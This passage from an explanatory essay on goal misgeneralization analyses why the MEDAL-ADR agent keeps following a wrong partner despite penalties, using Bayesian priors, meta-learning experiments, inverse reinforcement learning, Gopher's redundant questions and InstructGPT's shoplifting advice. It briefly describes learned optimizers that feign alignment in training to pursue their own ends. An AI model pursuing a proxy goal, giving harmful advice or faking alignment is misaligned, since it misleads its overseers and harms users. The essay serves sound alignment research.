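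| Sphere entered | With the expert | With the anti-expert | Orders still possible in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, +1 | A, +1 | 12 |
| Second | B, +1 | C, −1 | 6 |
| Third | C, +1 | E, −1 | 2 |
| Fourth | D, +1 | B, −1 | 1 |

The point for B shows that A and B are neighbours, and the penalty for C shows that A and C aren't. Each result rules out half of the orders. After four spheres, an agent that knew the rules and made full use of its rewards could have identified the correct order with either partner. If it followed each partner for ten spheres, it would earn 10 points with the expert and −8 with the anti-expert. The agent's history contains enough evidence to correct its goal, so the fault is in how the agent uses it.

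The Cultural General Intelligence Team finds the failure unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, and suggests training with more varied partners. "Take the order from the partner" and "take the order from the partner unless your own rewards contradict it" are different goal-inference procedures. Training with experts who never went to a wrong sphere didn't distinguish between them, so it gave the agent no incentive to learn the more cautious one.

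Training may even have taught the agent to respond to a penalty by following its partner more closely. Its partner in training was a perfect expert, so the agent lost points only when it strayed from the expert's route or misremembered it, and staying closer to the expert was the best remedy. With an anti-expert, that response would lead to more penalties. This is conjecture about what the network learned, but it would explain why repeated penalties didn't make the agent stop following.

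One could object that this isn't goal misgeneralization. MEDAL-ADR can't solve the task without a partner, so it may have followed the anti-expert because it couldn't find the right order alone. In that case, it lacked a capability that the intended goal requires. Shah and colleagues list the capabilities it retained as travelling through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither includes finding an order by trial and error.

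The objection has some force against the proposed ideal behaviour, in which the agent follows the anti-expert to the first penalty and then explores until it finds the right order. MEDAL-ADR might have needed a good deal of further training to do that. But it could have done better without finding the order. If it had stopped entering spheres after the first penalty, it would have finished with 0 points. Instead, it navigated skilfully to further spheres in the anti-expert's order, and entering them took its score below 0. An inability to explore can't explain why it kept going, since stopping required no exploration.

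Shah and colleagues say they found this example "in the wild". They had designed others, such as Monster Gridworld, to produce goal misgeneralization, but the Cultural General Intelligence Team had built MEDAL-ADR for a different purpose. Edward Hughes, a member of that team, pointed the example out to them. Shah and colleagues added the anti-expert for their test, but they didn't have to change the agent or its training to make it fail. The example is therefore better evidence than the designed ones that goal misgeneralization can arise from ordinary training, although one agent isn't enough to tell how common it is.

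## Where a learned goal-inference procedure can break

In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, MEDAL-ADR kept following an anti-expert. To infer a goal from a history of observations, a procedure has to select the observations that bear on the goal, assume how reliable their source is, weigh observations that conflict, and store the conclusion in a form that later observations can revise. A fault in any of these steps could keep an agent following a partner who is wrong, and the experiment doesn't show which one caused the failure.

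A network trained as a whole may not have a separate part for each step. The steps describe what the procedure f has to achieve, and there is a theory of what an ideally trained agent would do at each one.

### Training as a source of prior beliefs

The theory treats a memory-based agent as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for an agent that makes predictions. In each training episode, a program draws a hidden task θ with probability P(θ), then generates observations from that task. The network sees the observations but not θ. The less probability it gave to the observation that came next, the more training penalises it. On average, the best possible predictor is

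P(next | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(next | θ, h).

This averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the history h. Those weights follow Bayes' rule:

P(θ | h, new observation) ∝ P(θ | h) · P(new observation | θ, h),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Training pushes the network towards this rule because, in data generated this way, the next observation occurs with the frequencies the rule gives. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the ideal probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), so two heads in three tosses give 3/5. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on such coins and found that its memory states formed a pattern much like a table of the possible counts of heads and tails.

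An agent that acts for reward is a harder case because its actions affect what it observes, but its prior is still the distribution of tasks in training, whatever the designers think is likely. The argument assumes that the true task could have appeared in training and that training finds the best possible network. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption very strong.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough that the ideal behaviour could be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. LSTM agents trained on 20-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents.

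The researchers compared the agents' memories by training a second network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's. Translating the LSTM's states into the ideal agent's states preserved the outputs well, but the reverse translation sometimes didn't. They think this is because the LSTM stores unnecessary detail. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal agent in the same state but may leave the LSTM in different ones. They also warn that training may not reach the ideal policy in more complex tasks, and that it is unclear what kind of agent would result.

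Later experiments with transformers, the type of network behind large language models, gave broadly similar results on familiar tasks. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer's predictions generally came closer to the Bayesian ones with more training and longer contexts.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, examined the priors themselves. They had a trained transformer continue a sequence many times using its own predictions, then worked out which task each completed sequence implied. This method estimates the network's implicit prior when the sequence starts empty, and what the network has inferred from real observations when it starts with them. With few training tasks, the implicit prior matched those tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the network's inferences moved towards those of a broader prior that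 included tasks it had never trained on, even though a prior limited to the training tasks would have been optimal in training.

The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar tasks. In one of the three kinds of task that Aswadi and colleagues studied, the transformer's inferences from unfamiliar data matched neither the narrow prior nor the broad one. The researchers can't tell whether the network departed from both priors or their method stopped working. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites earlier findings that transformers depart from Bayesian predictions on kinds of task they weren't trained on. It therefore tests networks against Bayes' rule without assuming that they follow it.

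The theory is thus a better guide to what training rewards than to what a network will do with a history unlike any in training. Ortega and colleagues note that what the network does with such a history depends on how it happens to generalise.

### Choosing the evidence

An agent may fail to use available evidence, or never look for it. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when training should produce an agent that doesn't look. The agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one. The risky option's average reward μ stays the same within an episode but varies between episodes, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. Individual rewards vary around μ, so one try doesn't reveal it.

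If the agent tries the risky option n times in an episode of T steps and then sticks with whichever option seems better, its expected return is

−n + E[ (T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0) ],

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after those n tries. The first term is the cost of finding out, and the second is the benefit of having found out. If σ_p is 0.5, the risky option is better in only about 2% of episodes, so exploring is rarely worthwhile. If σ_p is 2, it is better in about 31%. Exploring also stops being worthwhile if individual payoffs are so noisy that the episode would be nearly over before the agent had a useful estimate.

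Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM agents on many versions of this problem, and the agents fell into the two groups the calculation predicts. Some learned to explore and then choose. The rest always took the safe option, even in episodes where the risky one was better.

An agent of the second kind has a memory and receives its own rewards as an input, but its f is constant. The maze and CoinRun agents left open whether training could give a fixed goal to an agent with a memory. These results show that it can, at least in a simple task, when working out the better choice loses more reward on average than it gains. The fixed goal isn't an error by the standard of training, but it becomes one if the agent moves to a setting where the risky option is often better.

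Chance also matters near the boundary between the two groups. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a version of the problem where exploring was slightly better, changing only the random starting point. Some explored, while others never tried the risky option. Two agents with the same design and training tasks can therefore differ in whether they look for evidence.

In MEDAL-ADR's training, a penalty carried no new information about the order once the agent had seen the expert's route. The attention loss also gave the agent an extra incentive to track its partner's position, but not to track penalties.

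A procedure can also make the opposite mistake and count something as evidence when it isn't. Ortega and colleagues discuss agents that learn to predict what an expert would do in each task. The agent can infer the task from the expert's actions, because the expert knows what the task is, but not from its own past actions, which it chose without knowing. In the training method they describe, the agent therefore chooses the actions itself, and the expert's policy is used only to score them. If the training histories contained the expert's actions instead, the agent would learn to treat past actions as evidence about the task. It would later do the same with its own guesses, so one mistake would lead to another. MEDAL-ADR chose its own actions in training, so this probably doesn't explain its failure.

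### Assuming that the source is reliable

Even if an agent uses its penalties as evidence, how quickly it stops trusting a partner depends on how much it doubted the partner to begin with. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the agent follows its partner from sphere to sphere, and q is the prior probability that the partner is an anti-expert. Following an expert, the agent incurs a penalty with probability 0.05 at each sphere, through slips of its own. Following an anti-expert, it always incurs one. (This leaves out the first sphere, which always earns a point.) A penalty is then 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely with an anti-expert as with an expert, so after n penalties in a row the odds that the partner is an anti-expert are

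q/(1 − q) · 20ⁿ.

The corresponding probabilities for three different priors are as follows.

| Penalties in a row | Prior of 1% | Prior of one in a million | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 76% | 0% |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of MEDAL-ADR or any other network.

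Reducing the prior from 1% to one in a million only increases the number of penalties needed to push the probability past 50% from two to five, because each penalty multiplies the odds by 20. If the prior is zero, no number of penalties can raise it, because zero multiplied by 20 is still zero. An ideal reasoner with that prior would attribute every penalty to its own slips, even though the chance of ten slips in a row is about one in ten trillion.

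MEDAL-ADR's training partners never went to a wrong sphere, so a prior that matches its training gives zero probability to a partner who does. An exact Bayesian with that prior would keep following an anti-expert no matter how many penalties it received. But the agent is at best an approximate Bayesian, and it had probably never experienced a long run of penalties while closely following a partner. It could have generalised by abandoning the partner. The theory explains why training didn't require the agent to abandon an anti-expert, but it doesn't predict that the agent would keep following one.

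An experiment by Aswadi and colleagues shows how one network treated a possibility that its training excluded. They trained a transformer on sequences of coloured balls drawn from eight urns, each with its own mix of colours, then gave it 16 draws from a different urn. Its inferences matched those of a Bayesian who is certain that the urn is one of the original eight. The network had fitted the new evidence to the nearest familiar explanations, much as an agent might attribute an anti-expert's penalties to its own mistakes. But the experiment tested prediction, without rewards or partners, so the comparison is only suggestive.

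The calculation may also make very small priors look safer than they are. If one training partner in a million were an anti-expert, the ideal agent would learn to leave it after a few penalties. But a real agent that never learned to do this would lose almost no reward on average, so training would do very little to correct it. The imperfect proxies in the maze and keys-and-chests experiments persisted for the same reason. A network could therefore act as if its prior were zero when anti-experts were just very rare in training.

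Some evidence suggests an effect in the other direction. As Aswadi and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, their transformers began to allow for tasks outside the training set. An agent trained with many kinds of imperfect partner might similarly learn to doubt partners of kinds it had never met, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Weighing evidence that conflicts

With an anti-expert, the partner's path and the agent's rewards point to different orders. How the agent resolves this conflict depends on its prior and on how likely it considers a penalty under each explanation. In the calculation above, following an expert led to a penalty only 5% of the time. Suppose the agent's procedure instead treats that rate as 50%, perhaps because the agent was clumsy for much of its training. Each penalty then only doubles the odds that the partner is an anti-expert. With the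 same 1% prior, it takes seven penalties instead of two for the probability to pass 50%.

If the procedure treats penalties as equally likely with either partner, they don't change its belief about which partner it has. If training has taught the agent to respond to a penalty by following its partner more closely, each penalty makes the problem worse. In all of these cases, the agent could start with a reasonable level of doubt about its partner and still follow it for too long.

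This fault can look just like a prior of zero, since the agent keeps following its partner in both cases. Testing the agent alone might help to distinguish them. If it uses penalties to find the right order when alone but disregards them when it has a partner, it can evidently use its rewards, and the fault is more likely to lie in how much it trusts partners. MEDAL-ADR can't solve the task alone, so it may also have trouble using penalties in general.

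Recognising from penalties that the partner is wrong doesn't reveal the right order, so the agent also has to experiment and learn from the results. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), black-box agents have difficulty learning this when exploration takes many steps and looks very different from the behaviour that eventually earns reward. Gathering information earns nothing until the agent can use it, and the agent can't practise using information it hasn't gathered. This may be why penalties had so little influence on MEDAL-ADR, which would have gained little in training if it had stopped following an expert in order to experiment.

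### Storing and revising the conclusion

After the agent weighs the evidence, it has to keep the result in memory. It doesn't need to remember every observation. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are enough for the next prediction. But the memory has to be large enough for the task. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents trained without any explicit incentive to explore still learned to do so, but not when their memory was below a critical size. Exploration also depended on the environment recurring often enough for the agents to reuse what they had found.

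MEDAL-ADR could continue a route long after its partner had left, so its failure was probably not due to a general lack of memory. It may have had more trouble revising what it had stored. In one recording by the Cultural General Intelligence Team, the partner followed the correct order for half the episode, then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent switched with it.

An ideal reasoner's response to such a switch depends on whether it allows for partners changing. Suppose the anti-expert in the earlier calculation is slightly less consistent, so that following it leads to a penalty 95% of the time instead of always. Each penalty now multiplies the odds of an anti-expert by 19, and each point divides them by 19. If the agent assumes that a partner is either good or bad for the whole episode, ten points at the start cancel out the next ten penalties. With a prior of 1%, the agent would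 need 12 penalties in a row after those points before it considered an anti-expert more than 50% likely. A partner who starts well and then goes wrong would therefore do more damage to such an agent than one who is wrong from the start.

If the agent instead assumes a 1% chance at each sphere that the partner has changed, its doubt never falls much below 1%. After the same ten points, two penalties are enough to raise that doubt above 50%.

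Agents can learn to expect change if their training includes it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) trained an LSTM on sequences from a source whose bias switched at unpredictable times. After a switch, the LSTM adapted about as quickly as an ideal predictor designed for such sources, even though it had no built-in mechanism for detecting switches. During MEDAL-ADR's training, the experts never changed from right to wrong, so it got no practice in discarding a partner's advice.

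Episode length can affect when an agent stops looking for new evidence. Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents in a grid world with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that varied. Agents with short training episodes learned to go straight to the small reward, while those with longer ones learned to search for the larger rewards first. All of them did worse when the test episodes were much longer or shorter than those in training. A rule for when to stop searching that works in training can therefore fail later, even if only the available time has changed.

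### Inferring goals with a wrong model of a person

The agents above learned their assumptions about other agents from training. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers usually write such assumptions down. The aim is to infer a person's reward function from the person's behaviour, which requires a model of how people turn what they want into what they do. Writing R for the reward and p for this model, the person's policy is

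π = p(R).

The learner tries to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. To do this, it needs a model of how the agent's goal leads to its behavior. If the engineers choose the wrong model, the learner may infer the wrong goal even from unlimited data.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that a learner can't also infer p from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't determine both what a person wants and how the person is irrational. In the flight-booking example, Alice has the weights (−1, −5, −3) and books the flight with the highest score. Suppose another person has the weights (1, 5, 3), and so likes expensive night flights with many stops, but always books the flight with the lowest score. The three flights on offer score 10, 12 and 13 for this person, who books the first, just as Alice does. The two would make the same choice from any set of flights, because reversing the signs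 of the weights reverses the ranking, and choosing the lowest score reverses it again. A third person might have no preferences and make the same bookings out of habit.

This problem is deeper than the underspecification in CoinRun, where moving the coin revealed which goal the agent had learned. No set of flight options could distinguish the three people, because they would make the same bookings in every possible situation. To help them, though, an assistant should treat them differently, booking cheap, direct, daytime flights for Alice and the opposite for the perverse customer.

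Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the learner much here, because the perverse customer differs from Alice only in two changes of sign, and a person with habits but no preferences may be simpler than either. A learner can rule out the perverse customer if it assumes that people usually choose things they like and can tell us when they haven't. These assumptions are sensible, but they come from what we already know about people, not from the bookings, and the learner's conclusions depend on them.

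Some wrong assumptions do little harm. A common model is that people choose better options more often but not always, so that, for two flights A and B,

P(A)/P(B) = e^(β(R_A − R_B)),

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the better one. Solving for the difference in reward gives

R_A − R_B = (1/β) · ln(P(A)/P(B)).

If the engineers assume a β twice the true value, every inferred difference is half its true size, but the learner still ranks the flights correctly.

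Systematic biases are more harmful. Suppose β is 1 and Alice prefers flight B to flight A by 1 unit, but she also favors whichever flight the website lists first by 2 units. If the website always lists A first, she books it about 73% of the time. A learner whose model ignores list order infers that she prefers A by 1 unit. Further bookings make the learner more confident but no more accurate.

If B were listed first, Alice would book A only about 5% of the time, so the learner could detect that list position affects her choices. But it would still have to assume that this effect is a habit to correct for, not a real preference for the first flight on a list.

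## Whether the two failures can be told apart

An assistant with the wrong model of Alice seems to work out what she wants badly, but one could also say that it perfectly pursues a fixed goal, "book whatever this model recommends". MEDAL-ADR can be redescribed in the same way. Shah and colleagues give its intended goal as navigating to rewarding points and its misgeneralized goal as imitating the demonstration. Imitating the demonstration is the same goal in every episode. If the agent pursues that goal, it has a fixed proxy goal that refers to its partner, and there may be only one kind of failure.

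### One fixed goal for every history

A comparison with CoinRun strengthens the objection. An agent with the goal "reach the end of the level" takes a different path in each level, but nobody concludes that it infers a new goal each time. Similarly, an agent with the goal "do what the partner does" visits the spheres in a different order with each partner, and it is unclear why this should count as a change of goal rather than a change of route.

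In the notation used earlier, the agent acts as π(h, f(h)). Let g* be the goal "pursue whatever f yields". This goal is constant, and an agent that pursues it behaves exactly like the original agent.

The redescription doesn't even need f. Take any policy π that always chooses the same action after the same history, and define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise.

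The policy always scores 1, the highest possible value, so it maximises U. For a policy that chooses at random, the construction still works if the history includes the random draws. So no behaviour could prove that an agent lacks a fixed goal.

But this construction gives a fixed goal to any agent, including one that infers every goal correctly, one stuck at the edge of the map and a robot lying on its back. Calculating U in a new situation requires already knowing what π would do there, so U can't help predict the agent's behaviour. A description of an agent's goal is useful only if it is simpler than a list of the agent's actions and still predicts what the agent will do in untested situations.

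"Imitate the demonstration" meets this standard because it is short and predicts that the agent will follow an anti-expert, so this version of the objection needs an answer. But the phrase is vague, since several goals could count as imitating the demonstration and they don't all predict the same behavior. Shah and colleagues themselves note that an agent has no unique "revealed objective", their term for the goal that best describes what it does.

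### Three goals that fit the same behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives an example of two goals that training can't distinguish by behaviour. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can. Disconnecting the lamp could separate them, because the agent that wants the lamp lit would then have no reason to keep pressing.

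MEDAL-ADR's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. The agent might be trying to stay near its partner, to visit the spheres in the order its partner demonstrated, or to visit them in the order that earns points, assuming its partner knows that order. The three hypotheses make the following predictions.

| Situation | Stay near the partner | Carry out the demonstrated order | Seek the rewarded order, trusting the partner completely |
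|---|---|---|---|
| The partner shows a wrong order and stays | Follows the partner | Follows the partner | Follows the partner |
| The partner shows a wrong order and leaves | Has nobody to follow | Continues the wrong order | Continues the wrong order |
| Rewards have revealed the order, and no partner has appeared yet | Has nobody to follow | Has no order to carry out | Continues the rewarded order |
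| Two partners have shown different orders and left, and only one order earned points | Has nobody to follow | Chooses without regard to points | Chooses the order that earned points |

MEDAL-ADR continued a wrong route after its partner had left, which counts against the hypothesis that its only goal is to stay near its partner. This behavior doesn't distinguish between the other two hypotheses, because both predict it. Repeating the experiment with more partners and more routes wouldn't distinguish between them either.

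The objection is right about an agent that wants to carry out the demonstrated order, since that agent has a wrong fixed goal that mentions its partner. But an agent that seeks the rewarded order has the intended goal and a false belief about how to find that order. Even if we describe this agent as having a fixed goal, that goal is the right one, and the fault still lies in how the agent interprets its evidence.

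### Tests that would separate them

One test is to give the agent clear evidence from its own rewards before any partner arrives. MEDAL-ADR can't find the correct order of spheres alone, so experimenters would have to lead it through a lap. They could use temporary walls that let it reach only the next correct sphere, then remove them once it has earned a point at each one. An agent that seeks the rewarded order should continue, while an agent that carries out demonstrations would have nothing to follow because it hasn't seen one.

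The agent might continue only because it tends to repeat its own path, so the test needs a control. The experimenters could keep the walls and the path the same but change the hidden order. Suppose the walls lead the agent through A, C, E, B, D. If that is the correct order, every sphere earns a point. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, every sphere after the first incurs a penalty. An agent that repeats the lap in both cases is just repeating a path, while one that repeats it only when it was rewarded is using its rewards. After the penalized lap, a fully competent agent could switch to the correct order, because with five spheres a lap made up entirely of wrong moves leaves only one possible order.

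A partner could then arrive and demonstrate a different order. This part of the test measures how far the agent trusts the partner. If it trusts the partner completely, it will abandon an order it has just confirmed for itself, as an agent that carries out demonstrations would. So the agent's behavior before the partner arrives separates the two hypotheses. The Cultural General Intelligence Team's episode with a partner who switched orders was a different test, because the agent had earned its points by following the partner and never had to show that it could act on rewards without a demonstration.

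A test with two partners who disagree avoids this problem. When the demonstrations contradict each other, an agent that seeks the rewarded order can't choose by trusting both partners completely, so it needs another basis for choosing, most obviously its own rewards. The partners would look identical to MEDAL-ADR if they appeared together, because its laser beams detect colours only for spheres. It would be better to show them one after the other, let the agent follow each for a few laps, and then leave it alone. Half of the trials should begin with the correct partner and half with the wrong one, so that a preference for the most recent demonstration isn't mistaken for a preference for the rewarded one.

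In either test, a clear preference for the rewarded order would be good evidence that the agent seeks it. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might not care about the rewarded order, or it might care but be bad at learning from rewards. A little extra training in learning from rewards could help show whether it lacks that skill, but might also change its goal.

Neither Shah and colleagues nor the Cultural General Intelligence Team reported running these tests in their 2022 papers. Shah and colleagues changed the kind of partner but kept a partner present throughout. The Cultural General Intelligence Team proposed moving the spheres when the partner leaves. This wouldn't show why the agent uses what it remembers, because an agent that carries out demonstrations and an agent that seeks rewards could each remember either a path or an order.

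### Stored goals and pointers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* offers a theoretical version of this distinction. The paper discusses how a trained system that searches for plans scoring well on an objective represented inside it could come to pursue the objective that its training rewards.

Training could build the objective directly into what the system pursues, and the paper calls such a system "internally aligned". Alternatively, the system could learn the objective from its inputs, as it learns any other fact about the world, and pursue whatever that knowledge describes. Its own objective then contains only a pointer to something in its model of the world, and the paper calls such a system "corrigibly aligned". Third, the system could know the training objective but pursue something else, performing well in training only because doing so serves its own ends.

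A system with a stored goal needs a complete description of it from the start and has no reason to change that description as it learns more. A system with a pointer can use a shorter description because it can fill in the details from its surroundings during each run. But it needs time and computation to work out what it should do, and it can make mistakes. The paper argues that these drawbacks could lead training to favour stored proxies. In its example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

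In the spheres game, the correct order changes in every episode, so the weights can't store it. If MEDAL-ADR represents a goal at, all, the goal must therefore be something like a pointer. In an agent that carries out demonstrations, it points to the partner's route, which is the wrong goal. Such an agent could know that the route loses points and follow it anyway. An agent that seeks the rewarded order has the right goal but is mistaken about what that order is, so convincing it that its partner is wrong would change what it does.

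However, the paper assumes a system with an explicit objective and a model of the world, and it calls its analysis speculative. Shah and colleagues don't assume that goal misgeneralization involves searching for plans. MEDAL-ADR's network may have learned a mix of responses, with no part that corresponds to either pointer. If so, the question of which goal it "really" has would have no definite answer beyond the different ways it behaves.

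### Whether a reliable goal generator must contain a goal

A pointer to the rewarded order would be the same goal in every context, even though the order itself changes. Researchers debate whether any agent that reliably finds suitable goals must contain something like this pointer.

An agent trained on thousands of games might learn to win games it has never seen. In a new game, it explores, builds a model of how the game works, and then settles on a goal. Whatever produces this goal can be called the goal generator. A compressed list of games and their goals would be enough for the training games, but not for a new one. So, the argument goes, the generator must derive the new game's goal from some representation of winning in general, or of something closely correlated with winning. On this view, an agent that infers its goals well has an underlying fixed goal.

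The opposing view is that the generator only has to recognise features that accompanied winning in earlier games. If every player has a gun and is either red or blue, the agent can guess that there are two teams and try shooting the other team. It can learn this association from past rewards without treating shooting as a means to a further goal. On this view, the agent has many goals, each suited to certain circumstances, and no reason to pursue what they have in common instead.

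Defenders of the fixed goal reply that these associations reliably lead to aims that correlate with winning, and they see no practical difference between having such aims and representing winning. Their opponents answer with an example from biology. Animals seek food, avoid predators and care for their young, all of which tend to spread their genes. An animal might do these things because its goal is to spread its genes, or because it wants only food, safety and healthy offspring. If it learned that it could clone itself, an animal that wanted to spread its genes would find this extremely important, while one that wanted only the other things would carry on as before.

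The opponents also question whether a generator could be reliable in a truly unfamiliar game. A game might look like a shooting game but reward players for standing still for 30 seconds. No generator could predict this. The agent would have to learn by trial and error what earned a reward, and it could do this without a single overarching goal.

A learned procedure f is stored in the weights, so it is the same in every context. The cloning example suggests that whether f counts as a goal depends on what the agent does when it learns that its current target no longer serves that supposed goal. Reliable performance can't settle this. MEDAL-ADR found the right order in unfamiliar worlds, but its network could have done so by representing either "the order that earns points" or "the order my partner shows", and both are constant across contexts. So even if a reliable generator must contain a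 constant goal, that goal may not be the one its designers intended.

### Copying that passes for inference

Simple copying can also look like understanding what a partner knows. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching for rewards in a ten-by-ten grid with walls. Four squares had average rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75. For ten episodes, some learners could watch an expert that had practised in the same grid for 120 episodes. All the learners then continued alone for ten more.

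None of the learners tried to infer what the expert wanted or believed. Instead, the researchers gave each copying learner one of two simple rules. One rule mixes the learner's own policy with a tendency to move towards the expert:

π = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_towards expert,

where ω sets the strength of the tendency. The other rule adds a bonus to the learner's estimate of how valuable an action is whenever it sees the expert take that action. The researchers tried each rule with a "model-free" learner, which learns values only from its own experience, and with a "model-based" learner, which also learns where each move leads and rehearses moves in its imagination.

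While the expert was there, every copying learner did better than the best learner without an expert. After the expert left, the learners that used the bonus rule kept doing well. The model-free learner that had moved towards the expert collapsed and did worse than a model-free learner that had always been alone, but the model-based learner that had moved towards the expert kept improving and eventually did best of all. Except for the one that collapsed, the copying learners also ended up with values closer to the expert's than those of the solitary learners. The model-based copying learners' predictions of where moves led were also closer to the expert's. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the learners had worked out what the expert knew.

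This complicates the evidence from partners who leave. A learner whose only social rule is to stay near the expert can do well alone afterwards, because following the expert takes it to rewards that it then learns from. That doesn't easily explain why MEDAL-ADR continued a wrong route, because a learner guided by its own rewards should have given up a route that had brought it penalties. The bonus rule could explain it if the bonus outweighed the penalties. The learner would then repeat actions it had seen, without representing an order or working out which order earns points.

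Keßler and colleagues didn't test a misleading expert, so this application of their rules is conjecture. They also didn't include a learner that infers the expert's goals or beliefs, and they note that such a comparison is needed. Their simulation shows that success after an expert leaves doesn't prove inference, but it doesn't show which behaviour would.

### Changing only the evidence

These difficulties are a reason to use a test that doesn't depend on what the network represents. An experimenter can hold the task fixed, change only the evidence about it, and see whether and how the agent's target changes. The target is the outcome the agent works towards in an episode, such as a particular order of spheres.

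In the spheres game, experimenters would keep the world and the correct order the same. They could change the partner's demonstration or the rewards the agent observes. After training, rewards affect the agent only as an input to its network, so the experimenters can alter the numbers it receives without changing which order is correct. The results would distinguish the following cases.

| Evidence changed | Fixed proxy goal | Procedure that relies only on the partner | Procedure that weighs both |
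|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's order | Target stays the same | Target follows the partner | Target follows the partner unless rewards contradict it |
| The observed rewards | Target stays the same | Target stays the same | Target moves if the rewards are clear enough |

The experimenters also need to distinguish a new target from a new route, since an agent with a fixed goal will still respond to evidence about how to reach it. If the direct path to a sphere is blocked and the agent takes a detour to the same sphere, that sphere was probably its target. If the agent goes to a different sphere after a new demonstration, even though the old path is still open, its target has probably changed.

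Sometimes the experimenters have to supply evidence that the agent would never gather. For example, they could take an agent that always chose the safe option in Lange and Sprekeler's experiments, make it try the risky one several times and observe high rewards, and then let it choose. If it returned to the safe option, its target would not respond even to good evidence. If it switched, it would be able to use the evidence but have no tendency to look for it. The two kinds of agent would behave identically in ordinary episodes.

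Someone could still describe an agent that relies only on its partner as having the fixed goal of doing what its partner shows, rather than a faulty goal-inference procedure. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, so the disagreement is only about the name. But this agent differs from one that always seeks the same order of spheres, because a better demonstration would correct its target and leave the other agent's unchanged.

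Such a result applies only to the sources of evidence that the experimenters varied. An agent that ignores its partner might still respond to its rewards. In the spheres game, only the partner and the rewards reveal the order, so experimenters can feasibly vary both. An agent that can read may also find evidence about its task in instructions, examples and documents, and the experimenters may not know which of these it treats as evidence.

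## Language models that infer the task from the prompt

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its weights don't change while people use it, but it can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This ability makes the model an adaptive agent whose context is the text it has read so far, including any instructions, examples, documents and records of its own earlier actions. These can point to different tasks, and the model may infer the wrong one.

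### Asking for the value of 6

In an early example, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic. They wanted it to ask a user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as j + o − 6 and then compute the answer. The prompt first described a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for any missing values and answers once it has them all. It then gave ten sample dialogues, in which every expression had exactly two unknowns.

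The researchers then gave the model expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. At each turn, they measured how likely the model was to ask a question or give an answer. It behaved correctly with one or three unknowns. With none, it asked a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had typed 6.

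The intended goal was to compute the answer with as few questions as possible, but Gopher's behaviour fits the goal "ask the user at least one question, then compute the answer". The two goals lead to the same dialogue whenever an expression has at least one unknown, so all ten examples fitted both. Gopher hadn't just learned to ask two questions, since it asked one or three when that was right.

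The written description covered expressions with no unknowns and specified when to answer, so it fitted only the intended goal. The context therefore contained enough evidence to identify that goal. The fault was in the goal-inference procedure, which gave the pattern in the examples more weight than the instruction. Gopher also made some arithmetic mistakes, such as answering −4 for 6 + u when u was −4. Those are capability failures, but after the redundant question about 6 + 2, Gopher answered correctly.

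Shah and colleagues treat the ten examples as the training data, although reading them changes no weights. Because the weights stay the same, the failure is easy to undo by changing the examples. If one of them had shown the system answering 6 + 2 immediately, "ask at least one question" would no longer have fitted them all, and a model that follows the pattern in its examples should have stopped asking. Ten examples of translation would have given it a different task. This is a prediction, since the researchers kept two unknowns in every example, but it follows from the model getting its goal from the examples.

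### InstructGPT as a doubtful case

A disposition learned in training should not depend on examples in the prompt. Shah and colleagues suggest InstructGPT as a possible case. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3 further on human preferences, aiming to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice, whereas GPT-3 only continued the same prompt with more questions.

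Shah and colleagues speculate that the further training consisted mostly of innocuous questions. On those, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same replies. If training gave the model the first goal, it had a fixed proxy goal much like the CoinRun agent's. The user's question contained no examples from which the model could have inferred that goal.

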